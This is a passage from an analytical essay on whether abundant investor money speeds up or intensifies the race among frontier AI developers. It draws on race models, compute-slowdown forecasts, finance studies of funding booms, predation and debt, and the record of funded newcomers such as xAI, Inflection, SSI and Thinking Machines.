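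A lab gains little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Gan also finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 would not slow the labs in his model, because it sets no limit on speed.

These numbers come from one author's illustrative calibration and are not estimates of what any company will do. The author used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the code. Gan's model has no capital market, so compute arrives at the same rate whether or not investors are enthusiastic. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and cannot change their research share when they get ahead. The calibration also breaks down if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

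Customers might reward a developer for safety, but this incentive could be weak. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which deals with everyday errors rather than catastrophes, a model's provider may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay the frontier

Gan's seventh equation gives the length of the takeoff period for any research share, which makes it possible to estimate what a funding squeeze would do. With his numbers, it reduces to:

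2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.828 × √(50% ÷ x)

T is the takeoff period in months, and x is the research share. Research capacity is the square root of the compute put into research, so it doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. The number 1.828 is 2^(18/12) − 1, which makes T 18 months when x is 50 per cent.

If a lab halves its research share to 25 per cent, the square root is 1.414, and the right-hand side is 3.586. That is 2 to the power of 1.842, so the lab takes 12 × 1.842 = 22.1 months. Halving its research compute delays the lab by only about four months, because compute keeps growing while the lab works.

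Gan does not calculate what happens if compute grows more slowly, but the same equations can be used to do so. The takeoff period requires a fixed amount of research, equal to 31.7 months of work at the starting capacity, so it takes 31.7 months if compute does not grow. If compute doubles every 12 months instead of six, research capacity doubles every 24, and the equation becomes 2^(T/24) = 1.914, which gives a takeoff period of 22.5 months.

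| Case | Research share | Compute doubles every | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 50% | 6 months | 18 months | 75% |
| Gan's halved research share | 25% | 6 months | 22.1 months | 66% |
| Extension: slower growth | 50% | 12 months | 22.5 months | about 71% |
| Extension: no growth | 50% | never | 31.7 months | about 63% |

The last two rows, including the chances of catastrophe, are not Gan's results. They are based on the assumption that labs keep their research and safety shares unchanged when money is short.

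Halving the growth rate of compute delays the finish by four and a half months, or 25%. If compute doubled every nine months, about the rate Epoch AI found for new AI capacity worldwide, the takeoff period would last 20.7 months.

Halving the research share and slowing compute growth cause similar delays, but slower growth reduces the danger less. A lab that halves its research share is slower from the first day, so safety knowledge has more time to build up before every stage. Slower compute growth has little effect in the early months and causes most of its delay near the end. The model may overstate even this smaller reduction, because safety knowledge in it depends on the share of compute spent on safety research, not the amount. A real developer short of chips would also have fewer for safety research.

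Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict much longer delays. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes people) that AI can complete with a given reliability. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
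2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of compute used for experiments.
3. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and the compute used for research and development grew at steady rates.
4. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, and if one halves, so does the other.

The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would double every 14 months. Going from tasks that take a working day to those that take a working month requires a little over four doublings, so the wait would grow from about two and a half years to about five.

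Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and the time horizon on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. After adjusting for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

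They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in the press. In those projections, spending follows the earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than if the old trend continued.

This forecast is already dated in some respects. OpenAI has since raised far more money and signed much larger contracts, so its spending may not slow when the company expected. According to Epoch AI, the time horizon also began growing faster in October 2024, which conflicts with the assumption of steady growth. If better techniques caused that acceleration, progress depends less closely on compute than the forecast assumes.

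The two estimates differ mainly in what they assume AI does for research. Gan assumes that better models make research faster, so his labs would reach the end even if their compute never grew. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck and explicitly rule out an acceleration driven by software alone. In their model, if compute stopped growing, the time horizon would soon stop growing too. A funding crash would therefore slow the frontier much more before AI could do most AI research than after.

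### Which uses of money change the incentive to race

Money that only helps developers work faster would have a different effect from money that makes each developer want to go faster than is good for the group. The table lists these two cases separately.

| What money changes | Direct effect on speed | Effect on the incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for every developer | faster | small or unclear |
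| Compute for one developer | that developer gets faster | depends on whether it widens or closes a lead |
| Number of developers | faster if newcomers bring new resources | usually stronger; weaker for Polborn if the prize is small |
| Size of the prize | none | stronger |
| Patience of investors | none | weaker |
| Promises with payment dates | none until they pay for compute | stronger |

Gan's formula for accepting a delay does not include the amount of compute. More compute can still affect the decision by changing how much danger another month removes, but it gives no lab a new reason to overtake the others. If investors gave every developer more chips, the main effect would be faster progress, without harder racing as defined earlier. This could still increase risk, since safety research might not keep up.

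**More racers.** Claim (a), that money intensifies racing, gets its best support from models that add competitors. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan all find that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In Gan's calibration, going from two labs to three raises the research share from 11 to 50 per cent, a larger change than any of the compute slowdowns above would cause. The claim depends on investors having created new contenders at the frontier, rather than making existing ones richer.

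**A bigger prize.** In Gan's formula, the speed of the race depends on the size of the prize relative to the business each lab keeps if it loses. If a rising stock market doubled both, the race would not change. It would speed up if investors came to believe that only the leader would be worth much, and slow down if they decided that several companies could prosper. High valuations therefore do not show that the prize has grown relative to what a losing lab keeps.

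Investment may also persuade founders that the winner will take everything. A funding boom would give founders who already believed this more means to race but little extra motive. RAND, a research organisation, modelled a race between countries in which the main motive is the advantage of being first, and found that the incentives favour acceleration. Governments can have that motive without venture capital, which fits claim (b), that beliefs drive racing and money follows.

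Cheap money lowers the discount rate, which makes investors more patient and reduces what a lab loses by waiting. The effect is small in Gan's model. Even if the discount rate fell to zero, a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it removed at least 7.5 per cent of accumulated hazard, compared with 8.3 per cent before. The effect could be larger for a company that would otherwise be close to running out of cash.

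None of these modellers includes debts or contracts, but Gan's formula suggests how they would work. If each month of delay cost a lab an additional 1 per cent of its value, for example because payments on computing contracts came due before revenue from a new model could cover them, the requirement with three labs would rise from 8.3 to 11.3 per cent. That is above the 10.6 per cent at which four labs already put as much compute into research as they can. Anthropic may face a cost of this kind from its fixed payments to suppliers, but its large cash reserve works in the other direction, because a company that can cover the payments for a year or more does not need its next model to arrive on time.

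## What finance research found in other industries

Economists have studied what happens when competing companies suddenly have more or less money, in industries from supermarkets to scooter rental. In the better studies, they guard against confounders by examining funding changes unrelated to the companies' own prospects.

### Money, patents and research

*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) examines whether venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young private companies, produces inventions that would not otherwise exist. It compares patents and venture funding across 20 American industries over three decades. Because venture funds tend to invest in industries where good ideas are already appearing, the paper uses a 1979 policy change that led pension funds to put more money into venture capital, regardless of how research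 was going in any one industry.

Industries with more venture capital produced significantly more patents. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3 per cent of what companies spent on research and development (R&D), but Kortum and Lerner estimated that it may have accounted for 8 per cent of industrial innovations. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, quoted their conclusion that a dollar of venture capital stimulated about three times as much patenting as a dollar of corporate R&D. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their earlier draft, *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, put the share at about 15 per cent. The result also comes from a time when venture capital was scarce and could go to neglected ideas. The leading AI developers already have abundant funding, so another dollar for them probably achieves less.

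*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how far high-tech companies' research spending during the American R&D boom of the 1990s depended on cash from their operations and on money from selling shares. Both mattered for young companies, but neither did for mature ones. The effects on young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the boom. OpenAI and xAI resemble the young companies. Google resembles the mature ones, although its plan to raise outside money in 2026 suggests that AI can strain even a mature company's finances.

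In *When Does the Market Matter?*, Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) examined whether overpriced shares lead companies to invest more. They ranked American companies by their dependence on selling shares and found that investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth.

Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005), in *Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?*, tried to separate overpricing from good prospects, since either can raise share prices. They reasoned that when investors disagree about a company and pessimists cannot easily bet against it, the optimists set the price. They therefore used disagreement among analysts' profit forecasts as a sign of a bubble. When disagreement rose, so did share prices, sales of new shares and real investment. Pessimists have even fewer ways to bet against a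 private company such as OpenAI, so this effect could be stronger there.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, asked whether investors back worse companies in a boom or riskier ones. Both kinds fail more often, but risky companies should also succeed on a larger scale. They followed 12,285 American start-ups, first funded between 1985 and 2004, through the end of 2010. They called a quarter "active" if investors funded more start-ups than in the median quarter of the same period.

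| | First funded in active quarters | First funded in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years, if later listed | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent, if later listed | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Multiplying the chance of listing by the average value gives about $38 million per start-up funded in active quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. This crude comparison leaves out companies that were sold privately and the larger sums that investors put in during active quarters.

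The pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for industry, the size of the first round and other differences. Going from a fairly quiet quarter (25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (75th percentile) raised the chance of failure from 20 to 35 per cent. Much of this came from the dot-com bubble. Leaving out start-ups funded between 1998 and 2000 cut the estimated effect by more than half, though it remained statistically significant.

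To test whether money caused the risk-taking, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to give buyout and venture funds at the same time, so money can reach venture funds without any new technology to attract it. The effects were larger when they used only the changes in venture funding that buyout fundraising predicted. They also found that the same investors, especially experienced ones, took more risk in hot markets. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, the business school, that in hot times all the usual projects get funded, "plus new, more radical things".

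*Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011) argues that a radical project needs several rounds of funding, and its first investors risk that nobody will pay for the next round even if the project is going well. That risk shrinks in a hot market, so investors start projects they would otherwise have avoided. The same could be true of a developer deciding whether to sign for computing capacity that arrives in 2028, since the contract makes sense only if money will still be available then.

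The test would fail if something else, such as a general appetite for risk, drove both buyout fundraising and bold venture investments two years later. *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2021) offers a theory in which optimism and innovation reinforce each other. Investors in the model dislike uncertainty but become more optimistic about one uncertain project when they can invest in several at once. Once there are enough innovative companies, a wave of innovation coincides with high valuations and a hot market for new listings. Under this theory, seeing money and innovation rise together would not show which started the wave.

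The start-ups also raised far less money than frontier AI developers do. Their first rounds averaged $5.5 million, while Anthropic's February 2026 round was more than 5,000 times as large. The study shows which newcomers investors will back in a boom, but not whether a company already at the frontier speeds up when it has more money.

### How money changes the way rivals treat each other

In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) describe investors who cannot be sure that managers are working in their interest, and so threaten to cut off funding after poor results. The threat disciplines managers, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the results poor, for example by cutting prices until the company's investors give up. Investors can deter this by promising funding that depends less on results, but that weakens the discipline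 on managers.

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes a newcomer with substantial initial funding that built a cable television network in Sacramento, California, in the 1980s to compete with the local monopolist. The monopolist cut its prices drastically, the newcomer's backers stopped providing money, and the newcomer left the market.

In AI, Google could try to exhaust OpenAI with a price war, because OpenAI's losses force it to keep returning to investors. Patient money would then protect the weaker company and could even calm competition, because a rival gains little by trying to exhaust a company with years of cash. OpenAI has more to fear from a price war than Anthropic does, whether or not Google has tried this.

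Debt can also make a company more aggressive. Suppose a company owes $50 million. A cautious plan would certainly bring in $60 million, leaving the owners $10 million. A bold plan has an even chance of bringing in $100 million or nothing, so it is worth only $50 million on average. But the owners would keep $50 million if it worked and owe nothing if it failed, so they expect $25 million and prefer the bold plan. If it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss.

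In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, Brander and Lewis (1986) applied this reasoning to two competing companies that choose how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. Producing more pays off when demand is strong. Indebted owners produce more because they ignore what happens when demand is weak, since the lenders would then own the company. A rival that knows this produces less, which makes the debt worth taking on.

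*Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995) found the opposite in American supermarkets. In the late 1980s, investors bought several supermarket chains with borrowed money that the chains then had to repay. When a chain announced such a buyout, its local rivals' share prices rose, which suggests that investors expected competition to soften. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in cities where many of the existing supermarkets had gone through buyouts. Chevalier's companion study, *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, found that prices rose after a buyout if the chain's local rivals were also heavily indebted. Where the rivals had little debt and were few in number, prices fell, and the indebted chain tended to leave the market. Bolton and Scharfstein's theory predicts that rivals will attack a financially weak company in this way.

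Fresard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, studied cash instead of debt. He compared manufacturers' cash holdings with those of their industry rivals, and treated import tariff cuts as sudden increases in competition that no single company had caused. Companies with more cash than their rivals later took market share from them, and gained most when the rivals had trouble raising money.

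Theory and evidence differ partly because debt affects both what a company wants to do and what it can afford. In Brander and Lewis's model, companies can always pay for the output they choose, so debt changes only how much they want to produce. The supermarkets Chevalier studied needed money to open stores or to keep prices low while they won customers, and debt repayments left them with less. The effect of debt also depends on how companies compete. Showalter showed in 1995 that debt can soften competition even in theory if companies set prices rather than quantities and demand is uncertain.

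AI developers have both debt-like obligations and cash. Anthropic's supplier contracts, like debt, give it a reason to gamble on strong demand, and it has the cash to do so. The supermarkets had debt but not cash. Fresard's result is therefore probably the better guide to Anthropic's behavior over the next few years, and Chevalier's to a developer whose investors have lost patience.

### Investors who profit from losses

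Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive rivals out and then raising prices to recover the losses. The US Supreme Court has called it "rarely tried", and since 1993 has required plaintiffs to show that the predator was likely to recover its losses. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan (2000) objected that judges relied on a view most economists had abandoned.

Wansley and Weinstein, who are law professors, argue that venture capital makes predation worthwhile even if the company never recovers its losses:

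1. Venture investors give a start-up a large reserve of cash.
2. The start-up sells below cost and uses the low prices to take customers from its rivals.
3. The investors, and often the founders, sell their shares to later investors who believe that the company will be able to charge monopoly prices.

Venture investors need a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, and they have to sell their stakes within about five or six years, so they value fast growth more than early profit. A private company can also hide its costs, which makes it harder for rivals to tell whether it is more efficient or merely better funded.

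Uber raised about $24 billion privately and used the money to lower fares and pay drivers more. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before its listing and did not report an operating profit until 2023. Benchmark, an early investor, had made about $5.8 billion by then.

The scooter company Bird tried a similar strategy and failed. It reached 120 cities within fourteen months by putting large numbers of scooters on pavements, but its rival Lime had venture money too and initially charged even less. Bird later reported a loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Abundant capital funded a price war but also kept Bird's competitors in business.

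Wansley and Weinstein argue that later investors may buy the shares even if they recognize this strategy, because a small chance of a monopoly can justify a high price. Their theory therefore requires someone to believe that one company could become dominant, but that person can be the next buyer of the shares rather than the founder. They also accept that selling below cost is not always predatory, since a start-up may be testing a product or attracting the first users to a service that needs many of them. To identify predation, they look for low prices that a company aims at particular rivals and keeps up for years.

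In *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applied the argument to AI. He wrote that investors were choosing a few winners before customers could, and that those companies might satisfy their investors only by "crushing all competition". He pointed to press reports about Anthropic's margins at the time. But he distinguished Uber's subsidies from the money that Tesla and SpaceX spent on factories and research, which he considered a proper use of capital. He also accepted that training large models is expensive.

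Anthropic's finances in 2026 look more like SpaceX's than Uber's. Its revenue in the first half of the year was about $16 billion, judging by its nine-month and third-quarter figures, so by the earlier estimate the compute for serving customers took about 15 per cent of it. Training, research and internal use took more than twice as much, and Anthropic still made an operating profit in the second quarter. So on average it was not selling below the cost of serving its customers, although it might still have subsidised particular products or customers.

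The position in early 2025 is harder to judge, because Anthropic's computing costs exceeded its revenue then but included research.

OpenAI fits the theory better, since its losses exceed its revenue. But the total does not separate losses on cheap or free use of ChatGPT from spending on research. Only the losses on ChatGPT use would be evidence of predatory pricing, and a company can give a service away for other reasons, as Google did with Search before it carried advertisements.

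The later steps are weaker still. More developers reached the frontier after 2023, so low prices had not driven rivals out. A dominant developer would also struggle to raise prices if others could catch up as cheaply as DeepSeek matched GPT-5's score, though building a frontier model costs far more than buying scooters. Existing shareholders sold only a small part of the shares in Anthropic's listing, though early investors can usually sell more about 180 days after a company lists.

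A listing also tests the theory, because the company has to publish its costs. WeWork, the office-rental company that Wansley and Weinstein count as another venture predator, unravelled shortly after it filed its registration document. Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares after it published its registration document. Bird told investors that Uber and Lyft would stop subsidising scooters because they were preparing to list. If that reasoning holds in AI, Anthropic should now be less willing than OpenAI to sell at a loss.

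An AI developer could still use investors' money to exhaust its rivals without selling anything below cost, by spending so much on training that smaller competitors cannot keep up. It could earn the money back later if customers want only the best model. Courts that compare prices with costs would miss this, and so would anyone who concluded that a developer wasn't racing because it had healthy margins on each sale.

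### What to expect of AI developers

The best-supported findings are that funding booms increase research spending and bring in riskier new ventures. Young companies that depend on selling shares should respond to a boom much more than Google or Meta. A developer with far more cash than its rivals should take business from the weaker ones.

There is some evidence that money makes companies more careful. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after cash flow fell, and dropped after cash flow improved. Preventing accidents costs money now and pays off later, so companies short of cash cut back on it. This favours claim (c), that plentiful money lets developers slow down. However, the main drawback of testing an AI model may be that it delays the release, and money cannot remove that delay.

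The biggest reason for doubt is that no study here examines a boom that enriches all the main rivals in an industry at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied booms, but not how companies treated their competitors. Chevalier and Fresard studied competition, but their results depend on some companies having more money or less debt than others. When investors fund OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, each can afford to compete harder, but none necessarily gains an advantage over the others. The closest parallel is Bird and Lime, but that is a single case about the price of scooter rides.

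## Whether big funding rounds bring new contenders to the frontier

Money could intensify racing most directly by funding more developers. Finance research found that booms bring in newcomers, especially risky ones, and in most race models, extra developers make a race more dangerous. But a newcomer can change how the leading developers behave only if it gets close enough to worry them.

### The companies and what became of them

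The table lists developers outside China that were founded in 2021 or later, raised at least a billion dollars and set out to build frontier models.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | First major model | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | $141.1 billion by June 2026 | Claude, March 2023 | reached the frontier; listed in November 2026 |
| Inflection | 2022 | about $1.5 billion | Inflection-1, June 2023 | most staff joined Microsoft in March 2024 |
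| xAI | March 2023 | more than $40 billion, including debt | Grok, November 2023 | bought by SpaceX in February 2026 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | about €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | independent, far behind the leaders |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | $7 billion | none by late August 2026 | independent |
| Reflection | 2024 | over $2 billion | Beam, October 2026 | independent |
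| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Inkling, July 2026 | independent; a third of the team has left |

Two more potential contenders each announced about $1 billion of funding in the spring of 2026. AMI Labs was founded by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, and Ineffable Intelligence by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind. Both are pursuing methods that differ from today's large language models, so the usual benchmarks may not show how close they are to the frontier.

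Investors often funded these companies before they had produced much. Reflection's valuation rose from $545 million to $8 billion in seven months, when it had about 60 staff and had not released a frontier model, according to MeteoWeb's *Sfida a OpenAI e DeepSeek* (2025). Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation five months after it started, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*.

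Even these sums are small next to the cost of competing. Thinking Machines plans to use at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's chips from 2027, and Nvidia's chief executive has said a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. In November 2026, Thinking Machines was seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). That would pay for about a tenth of the gigawatt, so others would have to finance the rest.

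### Who has held the record

In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, every model that had set an ECI record since the start of 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The same is true of the two records that followed in early September. At least one more record followed in the autumn, and its developer would need to be checked before extending this finding to December. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind another developer's model, but its separate index does not settle who set the autumn record.

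Whether big funding rounds have brought new contenders to the frontier depends on the starting year. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had raised roughly $700 million by the end of 2022. It then secured promises of up to $6 billion from Amazon and Google before Claude 3 Opus narrowly took the record in February 2024. City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* called the company OpenAI's "most credible rival". Investors therefore helped create one new leader, but no company founded after 2021 has repeated this.

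Counting only record-holders can also leave out a company that comes very close to the record. The next table compares entrants' scores with the best score any developer had reached by that date. It includes Meta, which used its own profits to relaunch its AI work in 2025.

| Model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 130.0 | 2.5 |
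| Grok-2 (xAI) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 136.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 161.7 | 19.2 |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 150.2 | 162.5 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.3 |

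Grok 4's gap is well within the uncertainty of the scores, so xAI was effectively level with OpenAI for a few weeks. Mistral fell steadily further behind, and its April 2026 model scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from sixteen months earlier. Inkling-Small scored about the same as GPT-5 from eleven months earlier. Reflection claims that Beam is comparable to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). GLM-5.2 scores 152 on the ECI, so if the claim is right, Reflection is about 14 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

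But the three record-holders were not always the top three. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers on its index, SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) fourth, and Google lower. Epoch's scores still put Google slightly ahead of Meta and SpaceX.

### xAI and the giant cluster

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, well after OpenAI and Google had built their leads. In 2024 it raised $12 billion in two rounds and built Colossus, a data centre in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI claims it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Grok 3 and Grok 4 followed within a year, and xAI's gap to the leader shrank from 5.9 points to 0.6.

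xAI is the best case for the claim that abundant capital creates new frontier contenders. Investors backed it before it had a model near the frontier, and their money bought it the scale to catch up. But OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after xAI released Grok 4 and moved 3 points ahead, apparently with far less training compute. By April 2026 the gap was more than 9 points, even though xAI had raised another $20 billion in January. Half of xAI's twelve founders had also left by February.

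SpaceX bought xAI that month in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*, the merged company released its first flagship model in July and agreed to buy the owner of the coding tool Cursor for a reported $60 billion in shares. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*, to Reflection at Colossus 2, SpaceX's second Memphis data centre. Investors who funded a new rival to Anthropic therefore ended up easing Anthropic's chip shortage, which may have done more to speed up progress at the frontier than Grok did.

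### Inflection and the move to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips. Its product was Pi, a friendly chatbot. In March 2024 Inflection claimed that its newest model came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

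Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, selling AI to businesses.

Inflection had a capable model and over a billion dollars, but no obvious way to fund the next, larger model. In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, the venture investor Sequoia Capital describes a wave of consolidation in 2024 that left five "finalists": OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies had matched GPT-4 and could afford to keep growing. By this account, a billion dollars was too little, and the boom made the shortfall worse by raising what the survivors could spend.

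The money still had a lasting effect. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and in August 2025 his group released a language model that Microsoft had trained itself. Venture investors had paid to assemble a team that gave Microsoft its own way to compete with OpenAI, which Microsoft had also funded.

### Safe Superintelligence, with billions and no product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, without selling anything first. In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, six times its valuation the previous September, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. It had about 20 employees, so it raised roughly $100 million per employee.

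Nvidia then bought a large stake in SSI in July 2026. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, and the deal would give it Nvidia's newest ones. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI said it would have ten times as much compute within a year. The size of the investment is undisclosed, but a source told The Information that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. By late August, SSI had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which suggested that a first product could be close.

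Sutskever argued in a November 2025 podcast interview that SSI's funding went further than it seemed, because larger rivals spend much of their money on products and serving customers. The argument has some merit, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 alone was three times what SSI had raised by then.

SSI could support either side of the dispute. It has no customers or product deadlines, so it is under less pressure to hurry than OpenAI, as claim (c) predicts for a well-funded company. But rivals cannot see how much progress it has made, and Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes it harder for competitors to agree to slow down. SSI had published no model by late August 2026, so outsiders have no evidence that it sped anyone up.

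### Whether the entrants sped up the leaders

Sequoia Capital wrote that by mid-2025 star researchers could command pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few apparently more. Sequoia had invested in several of the companies hiring them, but other accounts describe the same market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect such sums, in a mix of different forms of pay. OpenAI's research chief told staff that the company was revising its pay, and OpenAI later gave many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses.

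The bidding clearly raised the cost of keeping researchers, but it is less clear that it made any developer faster. The best ECI score rose at about 14.6 points a year between September 2024 and June 2025, and at about 15 points a year over the following twelve months. Meta narrowed its gap with the frontier from 11.6 points to 6 in the year after Llama 4, although it also changed its training methods and spent heavily on chips. Its money came from advertising profits, so the episode is weak evidence about speculative capital.

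New developers often lost senior people to established ones. Murati turned down a reported $1 billion offer from Meta for Thinking Machines in 2025, and Meta then hired away five founding members, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). Meta also hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and two other co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Thinking Machines had itself recruited from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each such move slows one developer, helps another and spreads knowledge between them.

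**Lower prices.** Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Republic World listed these prices in July 2026:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX) | $2 | $6 | 153.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1 | $6 | 156.2 |

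A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $3.20 with Grok 4.5, $10 with Opus 4.8 and $2.20 with Luna. xAI undercut Anthropic, but the next day OpenAI released Luna, which was cheaper than Grok 4.5 and scored higher. OpenAI is very unlikely to have set that price in response, so the comparison shows price competition but not that xAI caused it. SpaceX tried again in August with Grok 4.6. *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* (Ramesh, 2026) described it as a match for the best version of GPT-5.6 Sol at a much lower cost, though it scored 5 points lower on the ECI.

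Prices per token can mislead because a weak model may need more tokens to finish a task. In a study of 6,800 tasks, models with lower token prices cost more on a third of them, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Artificial Analysis therefore compares the cost of completing a task. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai made all the models that no rival model beat on both cost and quality. None of the entrants funded by investors since 2022 was among them, so the strongest pressure on the leaders' prices came from other developers.

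Developers rarely explain why they chose a release date, but the clearest cases of rushing a release for fear of being overtaken, such as the launch of GPT-4o, involve established rivals. In December 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 took the lead, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 days later.

DeepSeek, a Chinese newcomer, alarmed OpenAI when it released its reasoning model in January 2025, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But DeepSeek had not raised a large funding round, and OpenAI is not known to have made a comparable statement about xAI, Mistral or Thinking Machines. Republic World treated the release of Grok 4.5 a day before GPT-5.6 as a sign of an intensifying race. The timing suggests that SpaceX was watching OpenAI, but there is no sign that OpenAI hurried. It had just delayed GPT-5.6 because the US government wanted more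 testing.

### Whether more rivals could slow the frontier

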